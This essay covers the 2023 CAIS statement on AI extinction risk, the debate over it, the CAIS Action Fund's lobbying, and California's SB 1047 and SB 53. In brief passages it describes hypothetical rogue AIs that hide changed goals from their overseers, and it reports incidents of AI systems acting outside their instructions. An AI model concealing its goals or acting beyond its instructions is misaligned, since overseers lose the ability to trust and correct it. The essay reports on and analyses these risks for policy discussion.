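An archived copy of the signatory list from 31 May has about 376 names. CAIS labelled 161 of them "AI Scientists" and 214 "Other Notable Figures", and left one unlabelled. About 103 of the AI scientists were professors, and most of the others worked at companies.

The company heads who signed included Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. More than thirty signatories listed Google DeepMind as an employer, at least fifteen listed OpenAI and ten listed Anthropic. Together they made up about 15% of the names but dominated the top of the page and most of the news coverage.

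The best-known academics to sign were Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Stuart Russell and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote standard textbooks, also signed. The "notable figures" included philosophers, physicists, lawyers, economists and specialists in infectious disease, along with a former president of Estonia, the musician Grimes and a professor of art from Ohio. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which had been funding CAIS, was also in this group.

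Many of the signatories came from the technical research in which Hendrycks had made his career. Ian Goodfellow had co-written some of the first papers on adversarial examples, and Dawn Song had helped show that a few stickers on a stop sign could fool a classifier. Cihang Xie worked on defences against such attacks. Sharon Li, Jinwoo Shin and Kimin Lee built detectors for unfamiliar inputs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, and at least five of them signed: Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and John Schulman. The paper had set extreme scenarios aside in 2016, but seven years later these five endorsed a statement about extinction. Hendrycks and CAIS were therefore not alone in moving from accidents to extinction risk.

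Thomas Dietterich, who had designed the ImageNet-C robustness test of damaged photographs with Hendrycks, disagreed with him about the risk of extinction. Dietterich told VentureBeat that he was "baffled by the positions these prominent people are taking". He thought the greatest danger from computers was cyberattacks, such as ransomware or the sabotage of critical infrastructure.

The most conspicuous absence was Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta. CAIS noted in its press release that no Meta leader had signed. According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he dismissed existential fears as "preposterous" and compared them to the beliefs of an apocalyptic cult. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he still called such fears "extremely destructive" and blamed them for depression among some teenagers. A few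 lower-ranking Meta employees signed later, and a subsequent version of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists two of them, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. CAIS labelled both as AI scientists. Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu also signed after the first release.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had spent months warning that companies were releasing AI too quickly, still told the news agency AFP that the extinction threat might be "overblown" (The Star, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, 2023).

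### Headlines and governments

The *New York Times* ran the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn," and the BBC's was similar. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had signed the statement, was surprised. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same group of dangers as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that governments could surely spend as much effort on it as on future pandemics, which he considered a very low bar. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

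His mistake was understandable, because the sentence makes a claim about priorities, takes the risk for granted and gives no probability. A signatory might think extinction fairly likely, or very unlikely but still worth a great deal of effort to prevent because the loss would be total. CAIS's own publicity was less careful. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the dangers themselves and not just the attention they deserve. In the text, CAIS credited the signatories with "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, though signatures can show only that people are worried, not that they are right. The newspapers' headlines therefore did not greatly distort what CAIS had told them.

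Some journalists were sceptical from the start. German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the introduction was more than twice as long as the statement. Popular Science's headline, *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, was fairly typical of the reaction elsewhere.

The White House and the British prime minister responded politely to the statement but made no specific promises. People had laughed when a reporter raised extinction at a White House briefing earlier that spring, but nobody laughed when the statement came up. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied that AI was among the most powerful technologies of the day and that its risks had to be controlled before anyone could enjoy its benefits. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government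 was looking at it very carefully.

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute later that year. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger spent six months helping to establish it, left in early 2024, and has since described many of the methods in use as "silly" or worse. It would be rash to credit the statement for the institute, because politicians were already taking an interest. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden earlier in May, and Downing Street had mentioned extinction before the statement came out.

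### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics thought the statement would draw attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Timnit Gebru, whose work on face-analysis software had helped define AI ethics, compared the constant talk of extinction to a denial-of-service attack, in which a hacker floods a website with traffic to keep ordinary visitors out. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology told VentureBeat that a person can worry about distant and immediate dangers at once, but that research money and public attention are limited. He said the people who go unheard as a result are often marginalised people who have experienced the harms themselves.

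Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University researcher whose work helped make modern language models possible, was more concerned about legislation. His former supervisor, Bengio, had signed the statement, but Cho complained to VentureBeat that there were too many letters and that senators had heard few proposals for regulating AI's current harms or encouraging its beneficial uses. Techzine's *Prominent researcher downplays AI fears* summarised his view as being that the ominous rhetoric was distracting people from the uses and dangers of existing systems. Fortune (2023) reported a similar complaint from Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere.

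Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that the world in 2023 still faced a pandemic, a war involving a nuclear power and a changing climate. If the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they wrote, the companies should close their data centres at once, but if the danger still depended on some future scientific advance, more urgent harms should come first. Lazar and his co-authors also doubted that a society unwilling to deal with current AI problems would deal well with future ones.

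CAIS had anticipated some of this criticism. In its press release, it called addressing the harms people were already experiencing crucial, and Hendrycks said that the choice was "yes/and" rather than "either/or". In June, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave a longer answer, comparing the situation to medicine, where scientists study several diseases at the same time. It also argued that present and future risks are connected. Mass surveillance is harmful now and could later make a dictatorship impossible to overthrow, and AI systems that have absorbed racist or sexist views could help entrench them.

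The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because charities for different diseases do compete for money. It shows that someone can coherently care about both problems, but Riedl had already granted that. His complaint was about each problem's share of attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers publish 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 90 of them about present harms. After a dramatic warning they publish 300, of which 150 are about present harms. The share has fallen from 90% to 50%, so Gebru and Riedl would have reason to feel crowded out, yet the number of such articles has risen by two thirds. Whether the warning did damage depends on whether the share or the number matters more. The critics' position is stronger for research grants than for news, because total grant funding may hardly grow. Researchers later used surveys to test part of the argument.

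The connection between risks is a better reply, though a partial one. It gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about surveillance today. But someone rejected for a job by a faulty program has a complaint that doesn't depend on what such programs might lead to.

CAIS was most persuasive when it discussed laws. A one-page paper from mid-2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, endorsed three measures that others had proposed. Two came from the AI Now Institute, a research group that was often critical of warnings about extinction, and one from the European Union's draft AI Act. CAIS explained how each would help with both kinds of harm:

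| Measure | Present harms | Future risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal liability for developers of general-purpose AI | Gives victims of misinformation and biased algorithms a better chance of redress | Gives companies a reason to treat safety as a priority from the start |
| Regulation of development, including training data | Counters bias and the unpaid use of copyrighted work | May prevent badly specified goals and slow the growth of capabilities |
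| Human oversight of automated decisions | Lets a person catch and correct biased or false results | Lets people detect and switch off a hazardous system |

A law that serves both purposes needs only one campaign and one vote, so the two groups would have no reason to compete over it. The paper was minor, however, and hardly anyone who read the headlines in May would have seen it. The paper also listed slower AI research as a benefit, which someone who cared only about biased algorithms might not want.

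Fortune (2023) asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben why he had signed, given that AI might distract people from the climate. He replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years before, and always hoped that it might deal with one of these problems in time. In 2025, Nicholas Carlini, a leading robustness researcher and co-author of Hendrycks's 2021 agenda, tried to bring the two sides together. He placed catastrophe on the same spectrum as other harms from AI, but involving more capable models, and urged people worried about doom to talk to the public about risks it was more willing to hear about.

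### A fringe concern?

Sara Hooker, who led the research nonprofit Cohere for AI, described "almost a topsy-turvy world" in which public discussion treated extinction risk as the dominant view of AI. At the International Conference on Learning Representations that May, a major machine-learning conference, she had found it a "fringe topic", and the few researchers who talked about existential threats there told her they felt marginalised.

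Hendrycks disagreed, telling Roose that people inside the AI community mistakenly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many researchers were worried in private. Both accounts could be accurate, since Hooker was describing what people discussed at a conference and Hendrycks what they admitted elsewhere. Krueger's remarks about careers would explain the difference, and Hooker's observation that the worried minority felt marginalised fits Krueger's explanation.

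The list of signatories can't settle the question, because it doesn't show how many people saw the statement and declined to sign. The roughly 103 professors who signed include some of the most cited scientists in the field, but they are a small fraction of all AI researchers. If other researchers stayed silent for fear of ridicule, as Krueger suggests, their silence doesn't show whether they are worried. An anonymous survey would be a better test.

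Whether or not concern about human extinction from AI was fringe in 2023, it is not fringe at the leading AI companies now, though it remains disputed. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. About 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the US government to build tools for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The US Defense Department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected the extinction warning as a "doom loop".

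### Who gained from the warning?

Three of the most prominent signatories ran companies racing to build more powerful AI, and many people suspected their motives. Altman had just told the Senate that he wanted regulation, and he supported government licences for the makers of the largest models. Licences can protect the public, but they can also protect the companies that already hold them, because small competitors may not be able to afford the lawyers and tests. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

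Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told VentureBeat that talk of extinction helped companies argue that they should write the rules. He pointed out that Altman had threatened a week earlier to leave the European Union if it regulated OpenAI too heavily. Lazar and colleagues feared that companies profiting from AI would also expect to be trusted to protect people from its dangers. Dietterich was similarly suspicious of nonprofits, saying that CAIS and similar organisations raised money by persuading donors that AI might end humanity. He did not question their sincerity, and he admitted that researchers like him also had an incentive, because they win grants by promising that better AI will bring benefits.

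The AI industry was divided over the statement, which is the strongest reason to doubt that it was the industry's tool. Meta's leaders didn't sign, and Gomez of Cohere called such fears a distraction. But this division doesn't rule out self-interest among the companies that did sign, because regulatory capture usually benefits a few large firms at the expense of the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues also offered an explanation for why the companies didn't simply shut down. In a race, each competitor may prefer that everyone slow down but fear that if it stops alone, a less careful rival will take the lead. An executive could therefore sign the statement sincerely and continue developing AI. But an insincere executive would give the same explanation, so it can't show which signatories were sincere.

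The policies that CAIS later supported are more informative. In June, Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed making AI companies legally liable for harm caused by their systems, and discussed strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. They also suggested public control of general-purpose AI. Companies looking for light regulation would be very unlikely to have chosen either. A proposal that developers show a model posed minimal risk of catastrophe before releasing it for anyone to download was more convenient for some of the signatories. It would have burdened companies such as Meta, which gave its models away, more than OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept theirs private. None of these proposals was in the statement, so Altman and Amodei had not agreed to any of them by signing it.

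### Extinction by what route?

The 22-word statement does not explain how AI would kill anyone. Roose wrote that researchers who predicted large disruptions "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". Dietterich called the warnings extremely vague, and Riedl had not yet seen evidence he found highly credible. The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes its managing director, Sarah Myers West, who thought much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". Lazar and colleagues suspected that "risk of extinction from AI" implied a machine acting on its own, and objected that a "rogue human" with AI's help would be dangerous much sooner.

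*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June, was CAIS's main answer. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside noted that they had written it for a wide audience, unlike most of their work. They divided the dangers into four categories according to the cause:

- Malicious use: someone means to do harm. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In six hours it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.
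- AI race: competition makes people take risks that none of them wants. Rival armies might hand more decisions to automated weapons in order to keep up with each other, until an accident turns into a war before anyone can intervene.
- Organisational risks: an accident occurs in a complicated institution, as at Chernobyl. A company with a poor safety culture might ignore its employees' warnings and let a dangerous model leak.
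- Rogue AIs: the danger comes from the system itself. Its goals might change as it adapts to new surroundings, much as people's goals change over a lifetime, and it might hide the change from the people in charge.

This directly answers Lazar and colleagues, because the first item on the list is the rogue human they described. Only the last category requires a machine with harmful goals of its own. Hendrycks and his co-authors also warned that public attention might focus on the most dramatic risks, when some of the more mundane ones could be equally severe. The word "extinction" in their own statement had probably encouraged that focus.

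The overview explains catastrophe better than extinction. In its fictional story about bioterrorism, extremists use a leaked AI model to design a virus that kills millions of people but would leave billions alive. The drug-design experiment produced only a list of candidate molecules on a computer, which is far from a weapon. The case for extinction depends on further steps, such as a pathogen that nobody can contain or a system that nobody can switch off. Hendrycks and colleagues thought such outcomes possible and gave reasons, but they did not estimate how likely they were. They suggested keeping the risk below 0.001% per century, without calculating how far the current risk exceeded that target.

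They also used a wider definition than the statement did, defining an existential catastrophe as one from which humanity could never recover, including a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction. Some of their most detailed passages are about surveillance, censorship and the concentration of power, subjects that Gebru or Myers West might have chosen. CAIS could have included these subjects in its one-sentence statement of 30 May, but the statement would have been longer, and perhaps fewer company heads would have signed it.

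To counter malicious use, the overview recommends restrictions on access, legal liability, and research on anomaly detectors that attackers cannot easily evade, a line of work Hendrycks had begun as a student. Within weeks of the statement, the overview had thus put in print the demands that CAIS had kept out of the statement.

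## How did the centre move into lobbying, and what would SB 1047 have done?

By June 2023 CAIS had published proposals for governments. In July a second organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was set up to lobby legislators for such measures, with Hendrycks as its president. Its biggest project was SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

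### Why a charity sets up a lobbying body

CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, the law bars CAIS from election campaigns and limits how much it can lobby, which means urging legislators (or urging the public to urge them) to support or oppose specific legislation. The 2023 statement on extinction named no bill, so CAIS could promote it as widely as it liked, whereas campaigning for a bill counts toward the lobbying limit.

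The default limit is vague, since it only forbids a charity to make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities. Many charities opt for a formula instead. They may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the remainder, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity with an invented budget of $10 million could therefore spend

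$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + 5% × $8,500,000 = $650,000

and only a quarter of that could go on appeals to the public.

The Action Fund is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4), and no such formula applies to it. It may lobby without limit for its stated purpose, and may take some part in elections as long as that isn't its main activity. However, its donors get no tax deduction, as Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* records.

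Pairs of this kind are common in American politics, and they attract suspicion. The House Ways and Means Committee (2023) asked whether Congress should act on foreign money that influences elections through both types of organisation. The Action Fund reported no campaign activity in 2024. But the public copy of its tax return omits donors' names, as the law allows, so it doesn't show who paid for the lobbying.

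### A small staff with a growing budget

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's stated mission is to promote federal and state policies that reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI, a phrase its founders had already used in the extinction statement. Its *Action Fund Team* page describes the executive director, Varun Krovi, as a former congressional chief of staff who worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Hendrycks took no salary and worked about five hours a week for the organisation. The fund registered to lobby the federal government in September 2023 and held launch events in Washington the following July.

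Intellispect and Siviq, two websites that republish nonprofit tax data, give these figures for the Action Fund's first two years:

| | 2023 (from July) | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Total spending | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Fees to outside lobbyists | $0 | $501,237 |
| Legal fees | $16,415 | $476,914 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |

The zero on the 2023 return covers only payments to outside firms. The pay of Krovi and of Nathan Calvin, the senior policy counsel, appears elsewhere on the return, so staff could still have lobbied that year. The $501,237 for 2024 also leaves out staff pay and so understates the cost of lobbying. A charity with the $10 million budget in the example above could have paid those fees and stayed within its limit, but it would have had less than $150,000 left for lobbying by its own staff, which also counts towards the limit.

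The Action Fund was tiny by the standards of the industry it was trying to regulate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* found that registered lobbying firms took in almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first three quarters of 2025. The Action Fund's outside fees for all of 2024 were about 0.5 per cent of that, and some of its money went on a state bill.

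Whether CAIS and the Action Fund are separate depends on the definition. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* calls CAIS the parent, and Hendrycks heads both, but the Action Fund reported no related organisation in its 2024 tax return. Under the tax rules, that depends on who controls the board, and one shared officer isn't enough. The shared president matters more than the tax definition in judging whether CAIS became an advocacy group.

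### Which models the bill covered

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In California only a legislator can be a bill's author, but outside groups can sponsor it, which usually means helping to draft it and campaigning for it. The bill's three co-sponsors were the Action Fund; Encode Justice, a youth-led group concerned with AI; and Economic Security Action California, which campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, describes a bill that would require developers and their suppliers of computing power to adopt safeguards against "critical harms". This requirement remained the core of the bill through several rounds of amendment.

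The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a newly trained model would have counted as one if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications) and that much computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

The two thresholds were close together at 2024 prices. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10²⁶ operations take

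10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

or about $139 million. A run slightly above 10²⁶ operations passes both tests. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations takes about 21 million chip-hours and costs about $42 million, so it passes neither and falls outside the bill. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the bill was aimed at the generation of models after it.

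Different rules applied to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, had created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. The same amount of computing could therefore put a company inside the bill or outside it:

| Run, at the assumed speed and price | Cost | Result |
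| --- | --- | --- |
| Just over 10²⁶ operations, from scratch | $139 million | Covered |
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations, from scratch | $42 million | Not covered |
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuning a covered model | $42 million | Covered |
| 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuning a covered model | $14 million | A "derivative" of the original model |

The original developer also had to consider derivatives and take reasonable care that they didn't cause catastrophes. Read literally, the oddly drafted definition of a derivative covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excludes the cheap modification that a criminal would be most likely to attempt. The legislators probably didn't intend that, and they instructed courts to read the act liberally in light of its purposes.

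The dollar test would also have loosened with time. If chips became twice as fast and still rented for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost only $69 million, and a company could use up to 1.44 × 10²⁶ before the bill applied. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation. This would have protected small companies permanently, but it would also have exempted dangerous models that cost less than the threshold to train.

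### What counted as a critical harm

The duties were all about preventing critical harms, which a covered model would have to cause or "materially enable". The bill listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions, that lead to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
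- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, where a person who did the same thing would be guilty of a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so harm from a chatbot repeating a chemistry textbook would not have counted.

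Most of the harms listed in the Action Fund's bill resemble risks in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which CAIS had published the summer before. Weapons and cyberattacks fall under the overview's category of malicious use, and a model that by itself does what would be a crime if a person did it is close to the category of rogue AI. Unlike the accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, these harms counted only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A medical model like the one Hendrycks worried about in 2016 would have fallen well below that threshold if it had misdiagnosed a few hundred patients. The bill therefore covered only the catastrophic risks among those that ML safety researchers study.

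### What a developer would have had to do

Before starting the $139 million training run above, a company would have had to protect its computers against intruders, including well-funded and patient ones, who usually work for governments. It would also have had to be capable of a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. And it would have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that had come to rely on the model.

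The company would then have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms, what it would do about people modifying the model later, and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol would have needed enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff were following it. Senior employees would have been responsible for compliance. The company would have had to publish the protocol, and could have blacked out only trade secrets, confidential information and anything that might endanger the public.

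The bill would have let developers choose their own tests, provided they took reasonable care and considered guidance from bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute. This was sensible, because no existing test could show that a model was incapable of helping with a bioweapon, but it made much of the bill's effect depend on an immature science. Benchmarks of the kind that had made Hendrycks well known would have become legally important.

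Before releasing the model, the company would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, keep records good enough for others to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It would also have had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the model's actions could be traced back to it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not have released the model or used it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

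Within 30 days of a model's release and every year after that, the company's chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General. From 2026, an independent auditor would have inspected the company annually, and the company would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The company would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a model acting without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

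The whistleblower provisions were broader than the rest of the bill. They would have forbidden developers to stop employees from warning the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or to punish them for it, even if the model wasn't a covered one and the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers would have had the same protection. Developers would also have had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who used it a monthly update.

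SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies that operated very large computing clusters to find out who their customers were and whether they meant to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' computing. The requirement applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ each. If those chips managed 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice, they would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

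Only the Attorney General could sue for the bill's civil penalties. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that created an imminent threat to public safety, a developer could owe up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For the imaginary company, the maximum penalties would be about $14 million and $42 million. A developer could also owe damages, which would have been far larger than the penalties in a real catastrophe.

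### What the August amendments removed

Opposition grew over the summer, and on 15 August Wiener agreed to a long list of changes. Calvin explained them for the Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. As counsel to one of the sponsors, he had good reason to make the result look moderate, but most of his summary matches the final text.

The largest change limited when the Attorney General could seek civil penalties. Earlier versions allowed them against a developer that had broken the rules, even if nothing had gone wrong. The amended bill required actual harm or an imminent threat. If the imaginary company skipped its audit, the Attorney General could still ask a court to order one, but could not seek a fine.

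Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications, which had led some critics to warn that engineers could go to prison over a mistaken safety test. He replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law. Under that standard a court asks what a sensible developer would have done. One relevant factor was how the company's protocol compared with its competitors', so a careless industry could have lowered the standard. The CAIS Action Fund was now backing a much milder rule than the strict liability CAIS had discussed in June 2023.

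Wiener removed a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, from the bill. A California Assembly committee analysis from before August shows that the committee was already proposing to put the Division under a separate Board of Frontier Models, which Wiener kept and enlarged from five members to nine. An essay in the newsletter From the New World, which described the bill as a service to "AI Doom's billionaire donors", was therefore wrong to complain that he had merely renamed the Division as the Board and so abolished it "in name only". The essay has a better case about functions, because the Division's power to update the computing threshold, issue guidance and make rules for auditors passed to the existing Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval. The rules for auditors, previously advisory, also became binding.

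Some changes made the bill stricter. The amended bill required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of only sending them to the Division. Calvin also pointed to a narrower exception for public information. If a model assembled obscure virology papers into a usable bioweapon plan, the exception would not apply just because a specialist could have found the same papers.

### Supporters, opponents and three sets of polls

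The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Kris Yotam wiki article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments softened the bill.

Signatories of the 2023 extinction statement disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it. Elon Musk also backed it, though his company xAI would have had to comply. Anthropic, which had asked for several of the August changes, wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it, although Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement.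 The company argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, the most capable at any given time, and that a state law might drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were.

Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet. Many of the arguments concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. A developer might hesitate to release such a model if it could be liable for what strangers did with it. The August text partly addressed this by making a developer responsible only for harm that its own model had materially enabled, but it was unclear exactly what would count. Some opponents attacked the sponsor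 instead, accusing Hendrycks of a conflict of interest over Gray Swan AI, a safety-testing company he had co-founded.

Both sides had polls to show that Californians agreed with them. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if they caused a catastrophe without taking appropriate precautions. Support in its three polls rose from 59% in July to 65% and then 70% in August. A poll that CAIS commissioned from David Binder Research found that 77% favoured requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent, told its respondents about a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and companies that might take jobs elsewhere. Of those respondents, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

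The gap between 70% and 28% comes mostly from how the questions were worded. The Chamber's question was less accurate, because a small startup doesn't spend $100 million on a single training run. But the AI Policy Institute's question mentioned no costs, and few people object to appropriate precautions against catastrophe. The polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of safety testing, but they are weak evidence of opinion on SB 1047 itself, which hardly any respondents can have read.

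### Was the bill about the wrong harms?

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored harms that AI demonstrably caused, such as discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes. Timnit Gebru and others had made the same complaint about the extinction statement. It was stronger against a bill because a legislature passes a limited number of bills on a subject each year, and a law commits officials and money to one set of problems.

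CAIS had itself supplied some of the evidence for the complaint. In mid-2023 it had endorsed three measures as useful against both present and future harms. SB 1047 included only one of them, liability, and only for catastrophes. The bill did not cover training data or automated decisions about jobs or loans.

Defenders of the bill argued that it didn't need to cover every harm from AI, because the same legislature was addressing others in separate bills. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI laws that September, several of them on deepfakes. Defenders also argued that a law to prevent catastrophes has to pass before there is clear evidence of the danger, because the first clear evidence would be a catastrophe. The leading companies had already promised governments that they would test their models for dangers of this kind, so Wiener could say he was asking them to keep that promise.

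The last reply is the most effective, because it doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. If the companies meant their promises, the law would have required little more of them than paperwork and auditors' fees. The argument that law must precede evidence is weaker by itself, since it would justify a law against any imaginable disaster. It needs an independent reason to take this one seriously. In 2024 that reason was mainly expert opinion, along with early tests of what models could do. By October 2026 there was more evidence. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, attributed a public backlash against the industry to several months of incidents with rogue AI systems. Models that act outside their instructions are no longer hypothetical, but such incidents are still far from mass casualties.

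### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a disaster before acting, but his main criticism was that the bill sorted models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings or for critical decisions, so it would apply strict rules to a large model doing something trivial but not to a small one in a sensitive role. He wanted regulation to be based on better evidence about what AI systems could do.

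The arithmetic supports Newsom on the first point, since cheaper chips would have brought models of the same power under the $100 million line within a few years. But the obvious remedy was to lower the threshold or pass a second law for risky uses, and the veto did neither. His reasoning was also at odds with the campaign against the bill. He rejected it partly because it regulated too few models, while most of the companies had complained that it regulated too much. He may have held that view sincerely and still been glad to spare an industry that is very important to California's tax revenue. He asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state on what to do next.

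### The laws that followed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It drew on the experts' report and kept the parts of SB 1047 that make companies disclose things, while dropping most of those that would have controlled what they do:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
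| Safety plan | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for a narrower group |
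| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, $1 million is a small sum, so SB 53 relies mainly on publicity. A company has to publish its safety policy, and employees and journalists can then compare the policy with its conduct. The revenue test solves one problem with SB 1047, because a rich developer no longer escapes its duties when computing gets cheaper. The test doesn't address Newsom's objection about small models, because neither bill covers them.

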